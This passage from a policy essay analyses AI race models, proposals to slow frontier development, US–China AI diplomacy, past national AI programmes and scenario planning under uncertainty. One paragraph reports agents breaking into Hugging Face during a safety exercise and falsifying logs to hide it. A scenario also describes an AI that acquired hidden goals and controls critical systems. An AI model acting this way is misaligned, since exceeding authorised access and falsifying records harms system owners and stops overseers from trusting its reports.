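or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster for two teams with maximum enmity. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, each knows both.

| Importance of capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
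| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes risks because it would otherwise probably lose, while a strong team can be careful. The winner is therefore likely to be reckless only if both teams are weak. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the winner is likely to be reckless whenever they are close, even if both are strong. At maximum enmity, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance of disaster.

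Public information can be safer than private information when teams are less hostile. When enmity (e) and μ are both 0.5, the risk of disaster is 67% with public information and 78% with private. Adding teams usually raises the risk. When μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum, going from two teams to five raises the risk with no information from zero to 60%.

A team may not know its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Today's companies know much more, but nobody has shown that their methods lead to superintelligence.

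### When luck can decide the race

A country with a slightly better programme may still lose to a rival that has the right idea first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added this kind of luck to the earlier model. Two states each have a capability x and choose a safety level s, which gives them a performance of k = x − s. State 1 wins with probability

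e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The number m is the race's decisiveness, or how strongly performance determines the winner. If a state leads by 0.5, it wins 50% of the time when m is 0, 73% when m is 2, and 99% when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change the winner. States that don't know even their own capability are again at least as safe as states with private information. But public information is now safer than private information in less decisive races. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where enmity is high, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once decisiveness (m) passes about six.

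Public information about rivals' progress makes states compete less if it reveals a wide gap, because the laggard has little hope of catching up and the leader has little to fear. But if it reveals that they are close, they cut safety sharply. When luck matters a great deal, even close rivals gain little by cutting safety, so the calming effect is stronger.

A state may build more weapons because it wrongly thinks it is behind, as the missile race of the late 1950s shows. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had built 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Albert Einstein similarly said after the Second World War that he would not have promoted the atomic bomb if he had known Germany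 would fail to build one.

Open information about a close race can also speed it up. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own within four months. These cases fit the model, but they don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

The early uncertainty about the atomic bomb is closer to the present uncertainty about AI. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. The United States then greatly increased its spending and gave safety less priority. Stronger evidence that superintelligence is attainable could have the same effect.

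Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can make a race needlessly dangerous. Their example, excitement over language models in 2023, now looks weak because AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected. But exaggeration can still be dangerous. They suggest that a state might cut corners merely because it believes its rival considers the race decisive. For example, even if China's leaders doubt that superintelligence is near, they could still react to Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins.

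Neither model includes the chance that the prize doesn't exist. If it exists only with probability p, every payoff shrinks by the same factor and the states choose the same safety levels. A low p can discourage a government from paying for a race, but in these models it doesn't make a government already in the race more careful.

### How uncertainty can favour restraint

Rivals who don't know who would win have more reason to agree on safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, teams with no information choose a safety level of one half. Each team wins half the time, and the winner's AI works half the time, so each expects a payoff of 0.25. If both agreed to full safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would double to 0.5. A state confident of winning safely would gain much less from such an agreement.

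Either side could still gain by breaking the agreement, so it needs verification or another incentive to comply. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact is self-enforcing because both sides do better by keeping it. When the rewards of leading are high, however, it works only for some sizes of gap between the rivals. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, moderately hostile laggards avoid risky technology until they catch up, but a highly hostile and capable laggard may gamble on it.

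A government that waits can also learn whether there is a prize. In the earlier example, racing immediately had an expected net gain of $1 trillion before counting disasters. Suppose the government could learn within a year whether the breakthrough was possible, and would pay for the race only if it was. If the delay did not reduce its chance of winning, the expected net gain would be 0.05 × ($40 trillion − $1 trillion), or $1.95 trillion. Waiting would still be better as long as it preserved a little more than half of the $40 trillion.

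A government may learn very little by waiting a year, because AI progress can still look exponential when it is close to its ceiling. Waiting is most attractive when a latecomer can copy the leader cheaply, and least attractive when AI has begun to speed up its own development.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer by helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident during a safety exercise. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions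 of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and training. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
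3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei does not propose to halt training, and he expects that progress will still seem fast. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of capable agents. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk.

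According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the rival leaders Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the essay, and Altman promised to admit independent evaluators as well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

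Trump rejected the idea, writing on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). His opposition is an obstacle to the second step as well as the third, because companies need government help to coordinate.

The American lead limits how much time the democratic countries could gain by slowing down on their own. If Chinese models are seven months behind, and American companies halve their pace while Chinese companies keep theirs, China would draw level after 14 months. American models would then be where they would otherwise have been after seven months, so the slowdown would have gained seven months, less than the year or two Amodei wants. It could gain more if Chinese companies, with fewer American advances to copy, slowed too.

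### Chinese suspicions

On the day of Trump's post, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* reports that people in China also saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accusing Washington of trying to hold back China's AI and protect its own monopoly.

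The suspicion that a slowdown is meant to contain China makes more sense for a global agreement than for a slowdown by American companies alone, which would help China catch up. If both countries slowed by the same proportion, Chinese models would stay behind by the same factor, and China would have to accept second place for as long as the agreement lasted.

Amodei also gives Beijing grounds for suspicion by presenting pacing as compatible with keeping the American lead. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci notes that Amodei's essay defends export controls and calls China a "grave danger". He accepts that these arguments may be sound but thinks leading with them makes cooperation less likely.

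### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue at a round of trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

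On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims of the new US-China AI dialogue. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the two countries plan a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and expect to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. A week later, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

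Paul Triolo told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason for one government to alert the other. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He added that the channel for these alerts would last only if it protected sensitive information. A government that warns its rival that an agent has escaped its controls also reveals what that agent can do.

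Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Bessent said the understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The same week, Washington tightened its limits on chips and rented computing.

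Beijing has complaints too. After the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration, China's Foreign Ministry spoke out against closed and exclusive circles in AI, according to the Chinese news site 界面 in *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). The AI talks are also vulnerable because they are linked to trade, so a tariff dispute could interrupt them. The trade truce expires in January, and Washington was planning new tariffs, according to Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in December.

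None of this commits either country to slowing down. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says China is still close enough to believe it can catch up. The race models predict the most corner-cutting in that situation if the race is decisive.

### Mistaking a chosen slowdown for a stall

Outsiders judge the frontier mainly by the models that companies release. If American companies held back their next models for a year of safety work, published time horizons and benchmark scores would level off, just as they would if present methods had stopped working.

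A rival could mistake a deliberate slowdown for a technical limit, or the reverse. If China's leaders made the first mistake, they might stop preparing for more capable systems and be caught out when American companies resumed. They might also see a rare chance to draw level, and cut corners to take it. In both race models, a state that knows it is far ahead can take the most care, so a deliberate slowdown may be a sign of a comfortable lead, whereas a stall means the lead may soon disappear.

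Mistaking a stall for secret progress could restart a race after progress had stopped. A company whose methods had stopped producing better models would have good reason to say it was delaying out of caution, since investors would rather hear that than learn it had hit a technical limit. Chinese officials might then suspect that it was improving its models in secret, and race to match systems that did not exist, as the United States did with Soviet missiles.

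Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but Beijing would have to trust people chosen by American companies. A public limit on some common measure, such as the prediction error that Pachocki wants companies to report, would make a deliberate slowdown easier to recognise. The limit would have to cover models that companies use only internally. Otherwise a company could delay releases while its unreleased models kept improving, and a rival would have reason to doubt that it had slowed down.

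## How can a government plan without knowing?

A government that can't forecast AI progress can still look for policies that do acceptably well whether progress stalls, continues or accelerates. It can start the slowest work first, put off the most expensive commitments, and decide in advance what evidence would change its plan. In the twentieth century, Britain, Japan and the United States each backed a single view of AI's future instead.

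### Three earlier bets

Britain bet on slow progress in AI. In 1971 the Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. Lighthill described his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as an account of how AI appeared "to a lay person after two months" of reading and discussion. He saw promise in automation and in computer studies of the brain, but not in the work meant to connect them. He wrote that programs that proved theorems suffered from a "combinatorial explosion", in which the possibilities multiplied so fast that a more powerful computer hardly helped.

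Many people have blamed Lighthill's 1973 report for the "AI winter", the sharp slowdown in research that followed. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council had given the supposedly independent review a preliminary steer. Lighthill charged £491.40 for 39 days' work. The loss from research that was never done is much harder to measure, but in 1982 two advisers recommended a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh, where much of Britain's AI talent had worked. One of them, Roger Needham, had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973.

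Lighthill maintained that his report had helped Edinburgh to flourish by changing how the university organised its AI work. His doubts about the technology were also reasonable, since AI developed slowly for many years. But even a country that correctly predicts slow progress can regret losing the people it will need when progress resumes.

Japan bet on fast progress by one route. From 1982 to 1992, its Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran the Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of computer. *Aim of the Project* set out the central assumption that future computers would work mainly by logical inference from stores of knowledge. Given the facts that copper is a metal and that all metals conduct electricity, such a machine would derive that copper conducts electricity. Engineers designed the hardware and the programming language around this kind of reasoning.

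Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project cost ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). It had real technical results. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) praised it for showing that logic could be a single framework for designing machines and software, and for its large gains from parallel processing. The commercial results were poor. *The New York Times* called the project "Japan's Lost Generation" in a June 1992 report. In an extract published by Thayer Watkins, the newspaper listed the training of hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers as one benefit. Today's frontier models came from machine learning rather than programmed logic.

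The United States responded to Japan in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $1 billion over ten years. Planners assumed that better chips, parallel computers and AI software would advance together, and that military projects, including a self-driving vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots, would drive the research. The programme advanced parallel computing and speech recognition but never came close to general machine intelligence. DARPA had committed to a timetable that the hardest part of the programme couldn't meet, and it cut back its AI work before the decade was over.

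These sums were small by today's standards. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends as much in about four days as the whole Fifth Generation project cost, before adjusting for inflation. A government that invests for the wrong future now could lose far more money, as well as the time and people it committed.

In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven considered the planning the project's most valuable part because officials had gathered leading experts and built a consensus on the future. A consensus helps people work together, but it also means that nobody prepares for a different future.

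### Britain's five scenarios

Scenario planners imagine several possible futures and consider what a policy would achieve in each. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, sets out five scenarios for every department to use. It starts from six "critical uncertainties", factors that matter greatly for AI's future and are hard to predict, and scores each scenario on them from 1 to 5.

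| Scenario | Capability | Access to models | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The capability scores correspond to three trajectories. If progress is slow, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. If progress continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. If it takes off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all of them. These trajectories resemble all of the OECD's four classes except the stall.

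In *Slow Burn*, AI progress slows after 2028, a market correction hurts investment, and cautious organisations give AI little independence. AI is equally capable in *Open Frontier*, but freely available models are nearly as good as the best ones. Businesses get cheap AI, criminals can automate cyberattacks that last for weeks, and China becomes the main supplier outside the United States and Europe.

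*Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy* also assume the same level of AI capability. In the first, dangerous incidents lead allies to agree on safety standards, people stay involved in most tasks, and overall unemployment remains stable. In the second, two American companies dominate the market and employers replace staff wherever they can. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and British growth suffers because profits go abroad. In *Take-Off*, the leading AI system has acquired hidden goals in training and controls critical systems. The United States and China are too busy racing each other to investigate the warnings.

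These paired scenarios differ so much that a minister who knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 would still not know whether to expect a boom or a recession. Britain can influence some of the other factors, such as how dependent its hospitals become on one supplier, much more easily than the progress of the most advanced AI.

The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so officials can add a policy and see what changes. If the health service signed a ten-year contract for one American company's model, for example, it would overpay in *Slow Burn* as prices fell. In *Transformation Economy* its access might depend on Britain's relations with Washington, and in *Take-Off* the public versions would be about six months behind the best. A shorter contract, with records stored in a format other models can use, would cost more to manage but serve it better in all three scenarios.

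### What the scenarios share and what they leave out

The UK government lists seven findings that recur in most or all of the scenarios. AI keeps improving, if only because companies find better ways to build products around it. It could bring large benefits, but without government action it could also do serious harm. Office work changes even where few people lose their jobs. A handful of companies dominate frontier AI, while older capabilities become cheap and common. Adoption spreads unevenly, and global competition continues, led by the United States and China.

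The finding that the frontier will stay concentrated doesn't hold in *Open Frontier*, where many companies and countries compete there. The warning about harm is more useful for planning, because cyberattacks and misuse are threats even in the scenarios where AI progresses slowly, so spending on defence against them is unlikely to be wasted.

The previous edition, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), named three "low regret" areas for policy: reducing bias in AI models, teaching people to use AI safely, and strengthening international collaboration. Teaching people is the safest choice because a government can do it alone, whereas collaboration needs willing partners, and two of the new scenarios have hardly any.

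GO-Science, the British government's science office, changed the scenarios considerably between editions. It separated job displacement from adoption, because wide use of AI need not mean many lost jobs. It replaced "AI Disappoints" with *Slow Burn* because it no longer thought AI likely to disappoint conclusively. The first edition deliberately had no largely favourable scenario, but the later edition adds *Augmented Growth*, which is mostly positive. *Take-Off* combines two earlier scenarios, and its security score fell from 4 to 1.

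The new set still omits both ends of the range. Even at its lowest capability score, AI in 2030 is substantially better than in 2026, so officials can't use the set to test a plan against a stall that begins now. At the other end, the take-off starts in 2029, two years after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. AI has also improved quickly at software work since June. On the slow trajectory, by 2030 AI can complete software tasks that take an expert days, but GPT-6 Astra can reportedly do a week's work already.

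In the middle trajectory, AI completes tasks of a month or longer, starting in 2029 in *Transformation Economy*. If the recent trend continued, METR's time horizon would reach a working month by mid-2027. But if AI's performance on real work stays about 20 months behind its performance on test tasks, AI would complete a month of real work in early 2029. The British date is therefore plausible for real work, but later than the trend implies for test tasks.

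### The European alternative

In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios: a plateau, control by a few companies, international diplomacy after a safety crisis, an arms race, and a take-off. Each has two endings. The scenarios are built around whether AI will speed up AI research enough to bring rapid gains, and whether one actor will dominate development or several will compete.

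*Plateau* provides the test that the British set lacks, a scenario in which developers run short of good data, investors lose interest, and progress levels off by late 2026. In one ending, AI shares crash but people keep finding uses for cheap models. In the other, a last huge training run succeeds, a rival publishes a similar model, and hackers remove its safeguards. No plateau has appeared on schedule, but a government can still use the scenario with later dates.

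Neither group assigns probabilities to its scenarios. CFG turned nine factors into yes-or-no questions, which gives 512 combinations, and discarded those it thought implausible, inconsistent or unimportant. It ruled out an arms race before AI can automate AI research, because it thought governments would not treat AI as a security priority without the rapid gains such automation would bring. That seems too confident, since the United States funded the Strategic Computing Initiative to compete with Japan when AI could not do any research.

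### Choosing without a forecast

Officials usually predict what will happen and then look for a policy that suits the prediction. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for cases where nobody can predict reliably. Analysts test a proposed policy against many possible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then change the policy to reduce those failures and test it again. A full study may use thousands of computer-generated futures, but three are enough to show the idea.

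The payoffs below are invented. Zero means a country ends up no better or worse off than if it had done nothing. In a frontier push, the government spends heavily on national models and computing. Under an adoption-first policy, it trains people and buys existing systems. In a staged mix, it pays for some adoption now, prepares sites and research teams, and delays the largest purchases.

| Policy | Stall | Steady progress | Acceleration | Largest regret |
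| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier push | −4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Adoption first | 6 | 4 | −2 | 12 |
| Staged mix | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the same future. If AI stalls, the adoption-first policy scores 6 and the frontier push scores -4, so the push has a regret of 10. If AI accelerates, the adoption-first policy has a regret of 12. The mix never has a regret above 4, which makes it the safest of the three by this measure.

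A government with some idea of the probabilities can also compare average results. Suppose it fixes the chance of steady progress at 30% and calls the chance of acceleration a, which leaves 0.7 − a for a stall. The expected payoffs are

frontier push: −1.6 + 14a

adoption first: 5.4 − 8a

staged mix: 3.6 + 3a

The mix is the best policy if the chance of acceleration is between about 16% and 47%. Above that range the frontier push is better, and below it adoption first is better. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 20% or 45% can therefore agree on the policy. The forecasts described earlier fall on both sides of this range, so a minister who fully trusted one group of forecasters might choose differently.

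The table also shows how much knowing the answer would be worth. If acceleration and a stall each have a 35% chance, the mix has an expected payoff of 4.65. A government that knew which future was coming could pick the best policy for it and would average 7.1, so perfect foresight would be worth about 2.5 points. Real evidence is worth less, and a government shouldn't give up more than 2.5 points to obtain it, whether in money or in time lost by waiting.

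A government can invest in stages, using evidence as it arrives. For a large computing centre, it might first secure land, permits and a grid connection, then put up the building, and order the chips last. The early stages take the longest and keep most of their value if AI stalls. Chips are expensive and age quickly. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, a buyer who waits two years gets 2.2 times as much computing power for the same money.

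Waiting is also risky. If AI progress accelerates, other buyers will want the same chips, and the government may be among the last to get them. It could pay a supplier now for the right to buy chips later. Like an insurance premium, that payment is lost if the government never needs the chips.

### Signposts and their delays

A staged plan needs signposts, which are observations named in advance that would lead the government to revise the plan. The next table lists some possible signposts. The threefold threshold for AI's effect on research comes from CFG. The other thresholds are round numbers well above or below recent trends.

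| Signpost | Suggests slowing | Suggests acceleration | Delay before it is visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's time horizon | Doubles every 8 months or slower | Doubles every 2 months or faster | About 10 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Gains under 7 points in a year | Gains over 30 points in a year | About a year |
| AI's effect on the pace of AI research | Still under 2 times a year from now | Reaches 3 times | About a year |
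| OpenAI agents' success on research tasks of 4–8 hours | Under 45% in October 2027 | Over 80% in October 2027 | 1–2 months after measurement |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | Falls two quarters in a row | Doubles within a year | About 7 months |
| Largest data centre due by January 2028 | Under 4 million H100 equivalents | Over 6 million H100 equivalents | None, with over a year's warning |

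The ten-month delay for the time horizon follows from METR's margins of error. Suppose the doubling time suddenly lengthened from four months to eight. After t months, the horizon would be below its old trend by a factor of 2^(t/8). METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extended down to a bit less than half the estimate, and a shortfall that large would take nine to ten months to build up. If the doubling time instead shortened to two months, the horizon would take about ten months to rise above METR's upper margin. Results from several new models could make the change detectable sooner, and a shortage of long test tasks could delay detection.

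This delay is much more dangerous when progress speeds up. A government that takes ten months to notice a slowdown has mainly wasted some money. But if time horizons were doubling every two months, they would grow 32-fold in that time. A government should therefore act on weaker evidence of acceleration than of a stall, at least for cheap precautions such as extra security staff.

Construction and spending give earlier warning because they show how much compute companies will have in a year or two. They would not reveal an algorithm that achieved more with the same chips. Measures of AI's work inside companies come closer to showing that, but they depend on what companies publish. METR estimated that AI alone had sped up Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times, well short of CFG's threshold.

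Single signposts also give false alarms, as OpenAI's disappointing Orion model did in 2024. Suppose each of two signposts wrongly suggests a stall in 20% of normal years and detects a real stall 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, requiring both would cut false alarms to 4% but raise the share of missed stalls from 20% to 36%. Two capability tests full of programming tasks would share many of the same errors, so it is better to combine a capability test with spending or construction data. Officials would also have to check whether companies had merely chosen to delay releases.

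Some signposts concern how widely AI spreads rather than how fast it advances. CFG uses as one such signpost the publication of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times the compute of GPT-4. A government would see the publication within days, although it might have to estimate the compute. It would need to have strengthened computer security at its hospitals and power companies beforehand.

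### Objections to hedging

A government that hedges may do everything badly. Frontier training has a minimum useful size, so a country that pays for half of a competitive training run may get a model nobody wants. Ministers can also use "balance" as an excuse to give every department a little money.

A government that looks only at regret can miss this problem. Suppose splitting the budget reduced the mix's payoffs to 1, 2 and 1. Its largest regret would be 9, still lower than the other policies' 10 and 12, so the government would choose it. Yet at least one of the other two policies, the frontier push or adoption first, would have a higher expected payoff whatever the probabilities. Officials should therefore check expected payoff as well as regret. For a small country, a sensible mix might leave out frontier training and combine adoption with a specialised role in the supply chain.

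Governments can't always adjust later, because some choices can't be reversed. In the second ending of *Plateau*, governments ban the publication of very large models only after hackers have used one, and the ban doesn't affect copies already online. Closing a research group is also hard to undo, as Edinburgh's history suggests. Waiting can be irreversible too, if a country turns out to need a data centre sooner than anyone can build one.

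A table of points also handles catastrophes poorly. If a policy could lead to the loss of control described in *Take-Off*, no number of good years under a stall would make up for it. A government can first reject policies with an unacceptable chance of such an outcome, then compare regrets among the rest. This is hard because people disagree about which policies to reject. Some would reject a frontier push because it would add to the race, while others would reject staying out of the race, and robust decision making can't settle who is right.

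Scenarios are also easy to ignore or use selectively. The British health department tested its plans against *Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off*, but not against the two slow-progress scenarios. It treated advanced AI as certain and asked only how the health system would use it. The department can therefore learn from the exercise how it would cope with too much change, but not what it would lose by preparing for systems that never arrive.

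Delay can make scenarios useless as well. GO-Science dated its first edition January 2024, but the government published it only in April 2025. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 13-fold in those 15 months. Officials can also steer an exercise towards the answer they want, as the Science Research Council did with Lighthill.

Scenarios are harder to ignore when a budget depends on them. A finance ministry could approve money for the land and grid connection now, and release the money for chips only if named signposts pass set thresholds by a fixed date. It could also require a minister who overrides the result to explain the decision to parliament. Such rules would sometimes force a review at an awkward moment or on misleading evidence, so they should require ministers to make a decision rather than release or withhold the money automatically.
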